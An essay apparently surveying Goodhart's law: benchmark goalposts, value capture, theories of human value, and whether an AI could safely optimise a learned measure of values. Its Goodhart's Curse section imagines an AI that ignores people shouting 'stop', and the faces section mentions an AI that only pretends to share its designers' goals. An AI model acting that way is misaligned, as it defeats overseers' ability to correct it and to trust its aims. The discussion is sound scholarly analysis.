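When a machine passes a test that people had associated with intelligence, sceptics often reply that the test didn't capture what they meant, and their opponents accuse them of moving the goalposts. Neth defends the sceptics. He argues that benchmarks are proxies for intelligence, and that when a system passes one without being generally intelligent, people learn how the proxy falls short and can often reasonably replace it. He includes the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a person exchanging written messages with it cannot tell it from a human. He thinks this test was never a definition of intelligence,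 and that people should revise it once they see its faults.

It once seemed plausible that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion. The program that did so in 1997 could do almost nothing else, which showed that chess was a poor proxy for general intelligence. A sceptic who changed the test afterwards was therefore learning from the result.

But a critic who may always change the test can never be refuted, because whatever a machine does, the critic can say that real intelligence lies in what it has not yet done. Benchmark designers can produce the same effect unintentionally. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, describes tasks that "remain hard for AI systems, yet easy for humans" as an important feature of the series. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduces a benchmark of 544 elementary questions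 and invites the public to add everyday questions that today's models still get wrong.

Selecting questions in this way can make a capable model look very weak. Suppose a model correctly answers 999 out of every 1,000 everyday questions. If volunteers try a million such questions and submit only the ones it misses, they will submit about a thousand, and the model will score close to zero on a benchmark made from them. The benchmark would be useful for finding weaknesses, but the low score would be very weak evidence of how the model handles everyday questions.

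Neth's defence works only if critics have some reason, apart from their reluctance to accept the result, to think that the system lacks general intelligence. They had one for the 1997 chess program, which obviously couldn't hold a conversation. They also have to let the result change their minds to some extent. If they cited earlier failures as evidence against a system's intelligence, then by the rules of probability they must count a pass as some evidence for it.

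ARC Prize does fairly well by this standard. It said in advance that saturation wouldn't be proof, it names specific things the games leave out, and it calls Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. The requirement that tasks be easy for people also limits how far it can change the test once models pass it. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that at least two members of the public had solved each task in the previous version without training. François Chollet, who devised the series, has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can make tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. Sceptics who accept this criterion can be refuted, although not by any single benchmark.

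### When people adopt the metric

Boring changed the meaning of a word, but people's goals can change too. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a relative who took a long European holiday with two friends, John and Shelley. She had looked forward to operas and long dinners, but John and Shelley refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when their Fitbits showed they had not reached the day's target. Nguyen guesses that they had never consciously decided to make steps so important.

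He calls this value capture. It begins with someone whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so. They meet a simplified version of those values in their surroundings, usually a number, and this version comes to dominate their practical reasoning. Nguyen's other examples are citation rates, school grades and likes on social media. He thinks people are vulnerable because crisp measures have an advantage over vaguer values, both in private thought and when people have to justify themselves to others.

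Nguyen's account of value capture excludes people who use a metric "under full reflective control", choosing and adjusting it in light of their wider values. A patient who counts steps because her doctor suggested it, and stops when her knee hurts, is using the count as a proxy. Games also differ from value capture, because players adopt a simple goal such as checkmate only while the game lasts.

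The correction test helps show whether the step count has become constitutive for John. Suppose his Fitbit credited him with 2,000 steps for a bumpy bus ride. If he felt he had cheated and went for a walk, his goal would still be to walk, and the display would be evidence that he had. If he went happily to bed, his goal would be the recorded number. If a doctor told him that all this walking was damaging his heart and he stopped, he would have wanted health all along but lost sight of that goal, like the managers who forget that their measures are imperfect.

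The recorded number defines what John wants only in the second case, and only for him. His decision doesn't bind his doctor, or Shelley if she still walks for her health. In chess, by contrast, the rules settle who has won for both players and everyone watching. Pursuing more recorded steps is now Goodhart-free in the strict sense for John, but only because he no longer wants anything that the number could fail to track.

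### What makes value capture a loss

If John has what he wants, it is not obvious why the change should be called a loss. Neth believes his model of proxies explains why value capture is often bad. The explanation works as long as John still cares about music and friendship, which the step count leaves out. But the model compares results using a fixed true value. If capture is complete and John now values only steps, his true value and his proxy are the same, and the model shows no loss by his present values.

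One could instead judge John by the values he held when he planned the holiday. By those values, he would presumably have been sorry to miss the opera. But we can't reject every change just because it departs from a person's earlier values. Someone may take up running to lose weight and come to love it for its own sake, and few people would call that a loss just because the runner used to care only about weight.

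Nguyen attributes part of the loss to how the change happens. He argues that working out what to value is a core part of governing one's own life, and that a captured person hands that work to somebody else. He compares this to buying values "off the rack" when they should be tailored to a particular person and community. A person who adjusts their values from experience can notice that an evening at the opera was worth more than a walk. A step counter doesn't measure that difference, and a person who values only steps has no reason to look for it.

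This explains how John could lose something without regretting it. But most people also take many of their values ready-made from parents, religions or professions. Nguyen's complaint is more convincing against metrics because a tradition usually leaves its followers room to interpret it. "Be a good friend" can mean different things in different friendships, while 10,000 steps is the same target for everybody. Still, his standard assumes that shaping one's own values matters, and a contented John might disagree.

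The change also does harm that doesn't depend on John's values. Nguyen's relative had planned a holiday with two friends, and their Fitbits spoiled much of it for her, however satisfied the friends were with their totals.

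## Human values and whether any measure defines them

John can safely maximise his step count because he no longer wants anything else. People who ask an AI system to improve the world would rather it served the values they already have, so the system needs some measure of those values.

An optimist might argue that AlphaZero was optimised to win at Go far beyond human ability without harming anyone who wanted to win, so an AI system could perhaps optimise a good enough measure of human values just as hard and just as safely. The usual reply is that the rules of Go define winning, whereas nothing defines what people value, so every measure of human values is an evidential proxy that will stop tracking those values under heavy optimisation.

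The reply is only partly right about games. The definition of winning helped AlphaZero because the program could apply it correctly with little computation and use the results to correct its estimates. A definition of human values would help in the same way only if somebody could apply it and obtain the results.

Some game programs also do well with a measure that doesn't define what their designers want. In Breakout, an Atari game in which the player knocks out rows of bricks with a ball, the far rows are worth more points. A program trained on points may therefore aim for those rows first, even if its designers would rather it cleared the screen quickly. It still plays very well. Unlike the boat in CoastRunners, it has no way to score highly while playing terribly, because it can only move a paddle from side to side.

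Even if human values had no definition, that wouldn't prove that optimising for them must fail. Searching for proofs that Lean accepts is safe, although acceptance doesn't define truth. Several philosophical theories also offer a definition of human values.

### Pleasure

Hedonists, such as the eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham, hold that a life is good for a person to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. If they are right, pleasure minus pain defines how well a life goes, so raising that total always makes the life better, and Goodhart's law does not apply to it.

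Nobody has an instrument that measures a person's total pleasure or pain. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would continuously record how much pleasure a person felt. In practice researchers mostly ask people, and the answers can mislead. In a randomised trial that Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Daniel Kahneman published in 2003, doctors left the colonoscope in place for up to three extra minutes at the end of some patients' colonoscopies. The extra minutes were less uncomfortable than the earlier part but added to the total discomfort, yet these patients remembered the examination as less unpleasant than the other patients did. A hospital that tried to minimise remembered pain could therefore end up causing more pain.

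The theory itself is also in dispute. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had done them. If they are right, pleasure fails the description test. Hedonists answer that people may refuse because they prefer the life they are used to. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay.

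### Satisfied desires

On another theory, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. This explains what is wrong with the tank, since someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by believing she has written one.

Desires seem easier to observe than pleasure because people act on them, but actions also depend on beliefs. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle of petrol that he thinks is gin. An observer who considered only his choices would conclude that he wanted to drink petrol.

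To infer people's values from their behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how they make mistakes, and the behaviour doesn't settle which assumption is right. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made this point formally in 2018. A person who always chooses what she most wants behaves exactly like a person with the opposite desires who always chooses what she least wants. The two explanations are about equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help the observer choose between them.

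An optimiser could also satisfy more desires by creating ones that are easy to satisfy. Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but causes an overwhelming desire for another dose every morning. An addict with a lifetime's supply would satisfy a very strong desire every day. A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that this would greatly improve the addict's life, which is hard to believe. Parfit suggested counting only people's desires about their lives as a whole, which would include the wish not to be an addict. This standard is more plausible but harder to measure, because few daily choices reveal what people want from their whole lives.

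### What an ideal judge would want

People often want things out of ignorance, so some philosophers define what is good for a person as what that person would want if they knew more. Peter Railton, in "Moral Realism" (1986), describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed version of Lonnie would want the real one to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's theory clear fluids are good for him. Roderick Firth had proposed a similar standard for morality in 1952. He asked what an observer would approve of if that observer knew all the relevant facts, could imagine them vividly and had no personal stake.

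The ideal-judge standard gives the right answer when a user is grateful for dangerous medical advice, since the judge would know the danger. But nobody can consult the judge, so people have to predict what the judge would want. Doctors can often predict what a better-informed patient would want because they have seen many patients become better informed and change their minds. Nobody has met a person who knows everything relevant to the next thousand years, so nobody can use results to correct predictions of what such a person would want.

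In 2004, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a standard of this kind for a powerful AI, which he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The AI would predict these wishes and act on them where they agreed. Yudkowsky described this wording as poetic, and meant the proposal as a starting procedure that people's extrapolated wishes could revise.

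Defining human values as what people would want after learning more and reflecting would mean deciding whose wishes count, what those people learn and in what order they think about it. These choices may affect the result. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, suggests that even one person could plausibly arrive at different values depending on arbitrary features of how they reflected. If so, the definition picks out a range of values rather than a single set.

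Defining an ideal judge as someone who approves of all and only good things would avoid such problems, since that standard could never be wrong. It would also be useless, because one would have to know what is good to recognise the judge.

### Moore's open question

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore gave an argument that would rule out all these definitions. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether a torturer's pleasure is good would be like asking whether it is pleasant. But a person who understands both words can sensibly ask whether it is good. Moore concluded that nobody can define goodness as pleasure, or as any other natural property. By contrast, a person who knows the rules of chess can't sensibly ask whether the player who gave checkmate won.

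The standard objection is that an identity can hold without being obvious. Before the late eighteenth century, people understood the word "water" without knowing that water is a compound of hydrogen and oxygen. Water is H₂O even though the word "water" still doesn't mean "H₂O". Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made such examples famous in the 1970s. Goodness might likewise be pleasure, or what an ideal judge would want, even though the question remains open to everyone who understands the words.

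If a measure were identical to its target, that identity would protect it from Goodhart's law equally well whether it was obvious or had to be discovered. If a town pays a supplier by the quantity of H₂O in its reservoir, the supplier can't increase that quantity without adding water, even if nobody in the town knows chemistry.

However, someone has to establish the identity first. Chemists could examine samples that everyone agreed were water, and the samples' composition helped to explain their behaviour. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in the early 1990s that "good" works differently. If the inhabitants of a distant planet used "water" for some other liquid that filled their rivers, we would say that their word refers to a different substance, not that they are wrong about water. But if they used "good" for whatever follows certain rules, and we used it for whatever makes people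 happy, we would probably say that we disagreed with them about what is good. If so, finding out which property people's use of "good" tracks would not settle what goodness is, whereas finding out which substance "water" tracks does settle what water is.

Moore's argument therefore doesn't show that human values have no constitutive measure, but anyone who claims to have found one needs evidence for a philosophical theory. Someone who is 90% sure of hedonism and maximises pleasure accepts a 10% chance of maximising a proxy. The measured pleasure would be the same whether or not hedonism is true, so rising scores wouldn't reveal the mistake.

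### Goodhart's Curse

Yudkowsky is pessimistic partly because picking the option with the highest estimated value can select a bad option whose value was overestimated. *Goodhart's Curse*, an Arbital article on his idea, gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five each lose $20, and their errors have a standard deviation of $100. No estimate is biased, but one of the losing options will have the highest estimate about 90% of the time because their errors are so much larger.

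Correcting for the size of the errors would help, but the correction may also contain mistakes, and a search through enough options will tend to find them.

The article applies this to an AI that learns human values. It uses V for what people really value, T for the target the designers formally give the AI, hoping it matches V, and U for the AI's current estimate of T. As the AI learns more about the world, U gets closer to T, but any gap between T and V remains because the AI uses what it learns to estimate T.

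Suppose the designers define T by what human brains want most. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's behaviour as evidence about T, and it leaves the cat alone when they tell it that killing cats is bad. Later it scans a brain in detail and finds that, by this definition, brains want heroin most. From then on it ignores people who shout "stop", because it learns nothing new about T from their shouting.

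T defines success for this AI, so its actions are Goodhart-free in the strict sense with respect to T, although for everyone else T was only a proxy. A precise definition protects people only if it defines what they value.

One proposed safeguard is to keep the AI uncertain about its target and make it cautious wherever it is uncertain. For this to work, the AI must be uncertain wherever T and V differ, so its uncertainty is another proxy. In the heroin case, that uncertainty protects people only while the AI knows little about brains. The designers could choose a target that nobody can learn about, but then people's protests would not count as evidence about it either. They could also make the AI so cautious that it never underestimates a danger. But it might then never act, and the designers would be tempted to make exceptions for cases that looked safe.

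Arbital says that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, but offers a clue by comparing two optimisers. One maximises smiles and fills the world with microscopic smiling faces. The other maximises true happiness and produces more smiles than there would otherwise have been, though perhaps only one in 10³⁰ of the smiles possible. Smiles are a good sign of happiness because happy worlds contain many of them, but they are a terrible target because the worlds with the most smiles contain no happiness.

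Kwa and colleagues' theorems about heavy-tailed errors supply some of the missing conditions, but mostly for errors that are independent of the goal. The curse is therefore a serious danger for measures of human values, but no one has proved that it affects all of them.

### Values too rich to write down

Neth presents a related problem as a dilemma for decision theory, which recommends choosing whatever maximises a utility function. Such a function gives every outcome a number for how good it is. A broad utility function, which accounts for everything that matters, might be right, but people typically can't write it down and use it. A narrow one, such as income, is easy to write down but leaves out so much that maximising it will eventually do harm if his conditions on balance hold. He thinks the dilemma applies to cost–benefit analysis and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do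 as much good as possible with limited resources, because their metrics are proxies.

Neth argues that the axioms of decision theory do little to remove the need to write down a utility function for an AI. Decision theorists have proved that people whose preferences obey these axioms behave as if they were maximising some utility function. One axiom, for example, says that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c must also prefer a to c. Neth objects that an AI that killed everyone could obey the axioms too. He also argues that telling the AI to learn people's preferences is no easier than constructing a proxy, because under suitable assumptions learning someone's preferences amounts to learning their utility function.

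A more practical response is to specify more of what we want. If a car dealer pays staff for each car sold, the staff may sell cars at a loss. The dealer can prevent this by also rewarding profit. On this view, people often blame Goodhart's law for their own vagueness. They say "good" when they mean several specific things, reward one of them, and are surprised when the others get worse. Proponents of this view recommend imagining in advance how the result might disappoint and adding a variable to the measure for each possible disappointment.

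This is sound advice for a car dealer, who knows most of what matters to the business and can change the pay scheme next month. Human values are much harder to list. People have been trying to work out what "good" involves for thousands of years, and they overlook things that have never varied. Few people would think to list their friends being conscious, for example, but they would care a great deal if it stopped being true. A combination of two features may also matter even if neither matters alone, and a list of 4,000 features contains about 8 million pairs.

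### Learned faces and learned values

Nobody can write down exactly what human values are or what a human face looks like, but AI models have learned what faces look like from examples. Grace thinks they could learn human values in much the same way, which would give them a broad utility function without anyone having to write it.

Grace disputes Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, so that leaving out a single component could ruin the future. For instance, an AI that understood everything people value except their dislike of boredom might make them repeat one perfect moment for ever. Grace replies that although a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, trained models don't make that kind of mistake. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as a philosopher listing values might forget boredom. She shows eight faces from a website that generates them, without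 cherry-picking, and all of them look normal.

She also argues that an AI's values don't have to match anyone's exactly. People would probably still differ in their values after any amount of reflection, so "human values" includes a range of values. A future decided by an AI with values in that range would be no worse in expectation than one decided by other people. For her, the question is how close to that range an AI's values have to be and how close training will bring them.

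Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accept that a small error everywhere does little harm. If the learned value of every outcome is within ε of its true value, the outcome the AI values most is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the AI undervalues the best outcome by at most ε and overvalues its chosen outcome by at most ε. They worry more about errors that vary from case to case. A model may be almost perfect in simple, easily understood situations and much less accurate elsewhere.

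Other critics object to the comparison with faces. The website produces typical faces, whereas an optimiser looks for the outcome with the highest score. The equivalent for faces would be to search for the image that a face detector rates as most face-like. Such a search can go badly wrong. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that a classifier would score very highly. They found patterns that look like static or wavy lines to people, but that the classifier labelled as familiar objects with more than 99% confidence.

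Grace's defenders reply that nobody has to use a learned model this way. An image generator combines knowledge of what real pictures look like with a check on whether a picture fits the request. A planner could similarly consider only realistic plans and choose a good one.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor worked out a version of this idea called a quantiliser. It ranks plans of the kind people ordinarily make by the learned measure and picks one at random from, say, the top 1%. Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is a hidden disaster, and the measure gives every disaster the highest possible score. A maximiser would choose a disaster, but the quantiliser would do so at most once in 10,000 choices, because choosing only from the top 1% makes disasters at most 100 times as common.

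This safety limits what the quantiliser can do. The best 1% of ordinary plans may not include a cure for cancer, and selecting more narrowly to find one would increase the risk. The risk also grows with repeated use. If each choice has a one in 10,000 chance of disaster, 1,000 choices carry about a 10% chance of at least one disaster.

The faces are therefore good evidence that AI models can learn a complicated human concept, but much weaker evidence that the learned concept will stay accurate when a search looks for its most extreme examples. A model may also learn what people value without adopting it as a goal, much as a con artist understands what his victims want. Grace acknowledges this exception, noting that if training accidentally produced an AI that only pretended to share its designers' goals, its real goals could be almost anything.

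### How easily things people value come apart

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted features assumes that an optimiser can trade any feature for any other. In practice, many things people value tend to rise and fall together. For example, it is hard to make a city's residents much healthier without also making most of them happier. An optimiser chooses actions rather than entire states of the world, and most actions affect many features at once.

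An optimiser needs ability to raise one feature at the expense of another when the two normally go together. An imperfect measure may therefore still be safe for an optimiser of a given ability, provided the measure's error stays within some margin. That margin shrinks as the optimiser becomes more capable. But AI systems may also get better at learning what people value, so the outcome depends on whether the error in the learned values shrinks faster than the margin.

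This addresses the practical question better than the theorem alone does, but nobody has measured the error or the margin for human values. The experiments with reward models are the closest substitute, and their results are mixed.

Some pessimists respond that optimists bear the burden of proof, because there are far more ways for the learned values to fall behind than to keep up. But the number of ways is weak evidence of how likely each outcome is, because developers are deliberately trying to make the values keep up.

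### If there is no true goal

So far everyone in this debate has compared a measure with what people really value. The blogger nostalgebraist questions whether that comparison is possible, in a post that Kaj Sotala's *nostalgebraist: Recursive Goodhart's Law* (2020) brought to a wider discussion. Anyone who says that optimising a proxy gave a bad result must have a standard for judging results, but any standard they state has Goodhart problems of its own if examined closely enough.

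Brendan Long objected in the discussion that a goal can be well defined even if nobody can measure it. For example, a donor to a COVID-19 charity wants fewer people to catch the disease, and the charity would fail that donor if it lowered the official figures by bribing people not to report cases. Sotala replied that fewer cases are probably a means to something else, such as preventing deaths or helping society, and that following this chain of goals far enough leads to something nobody can define. Abram Demski thought that people who write down a "true goal" and a "proxy" have probably written down two proxies of different quality.

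Long's example still works if Demski is right. The bribes reduce reported cases without reducing infections, deaths or harm to society, so the donor can recognise the failure by any of those three standards without knowing which one is final.

David Manheim added that some disappointments are not Goodhart failures. A child with one dollar in a sweet shop wants everything and will be upset whatever he buys. A better measure wouldn't help, because he can't satisfy all his desires and hasn't decided between them.

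Charlie Steiner develops the sceptical view furthest in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts. He argues that people are physical systems, and that inferring values from such a system requires choosing how to model it. More than one model can fit. Suppose a woman buys cigarettes every day and says every day that she wants to quit. In one model, the purchases reflect her real preference and her words are just talk. In another, her words express her preference and the purchases are lapses. Steiner holds that both could be acceptable models of her, even to someone who knew the exact state of her brain.

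In the final post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he explains what would count as bad behaviour by an AI if there are no true values to compare it with. The AI might model people in a way they object to, for instance by treating every purchase as a considered wish. It might settle conflicts between models in a way they dislike. Or it might change the world so much that the idea of human preferences no longer applies, for example by altering people's brains until no model of their wishes fitted.

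Steiner's account is circular, because the AI also has to infer people's preferences about how it should model them. He accepts this. He also advises avoiding unfamiliar situations, but a reader raised the more practical difficulty that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if AI systems are inventing new technologies.

Some protections don't depend on true values. *Goodhart: Endgame* gives the example of trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they bring, until the dolphins learn to tear it into smaller pieces. The trainers can stop this by inspecting the whole pool before giving a reward. Such protections make cheating harder than honest work. A commenter on Sotala's post quoted a professor who similarly said that the only students who can cheat on a well-made exam are those intelligent enough to pass it fairly. With an AI, however, such checks work only as long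 as people understand what it is doing.

Steiner's view widens the range of values an AI could acceptably serve, even though doubts about true values might seem to make its task harder. An AI that had to match one exact set of values would almost certainly fail, but one that only had to stay within the range of values people could reasonably be said to have might succeed.

Goodhart failure can still have a meaning on this view, because optimisation has clearly failed if it makes things worse according to every reasonable account of what people value. Much of Neth's argument also still holds. To show that maximising a proxy leads to a worse outcome than the starting point, he needs only a ranking of outcomes, which can leave some pairs unranked. The comparisons on which all reasonable accounts agree form such a ranking.

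A world full of microscopic smiling faces is a failure by this test, because it contains no pleasure, satisfies nobody's desires and would appeal to no informed judge. A world of people kept permanently content on heroin is a less clear case, because a hedonist might welcome it. If no theory of value is uniquely correct, there may be no fact about whether the AI that produced the second world had failed.
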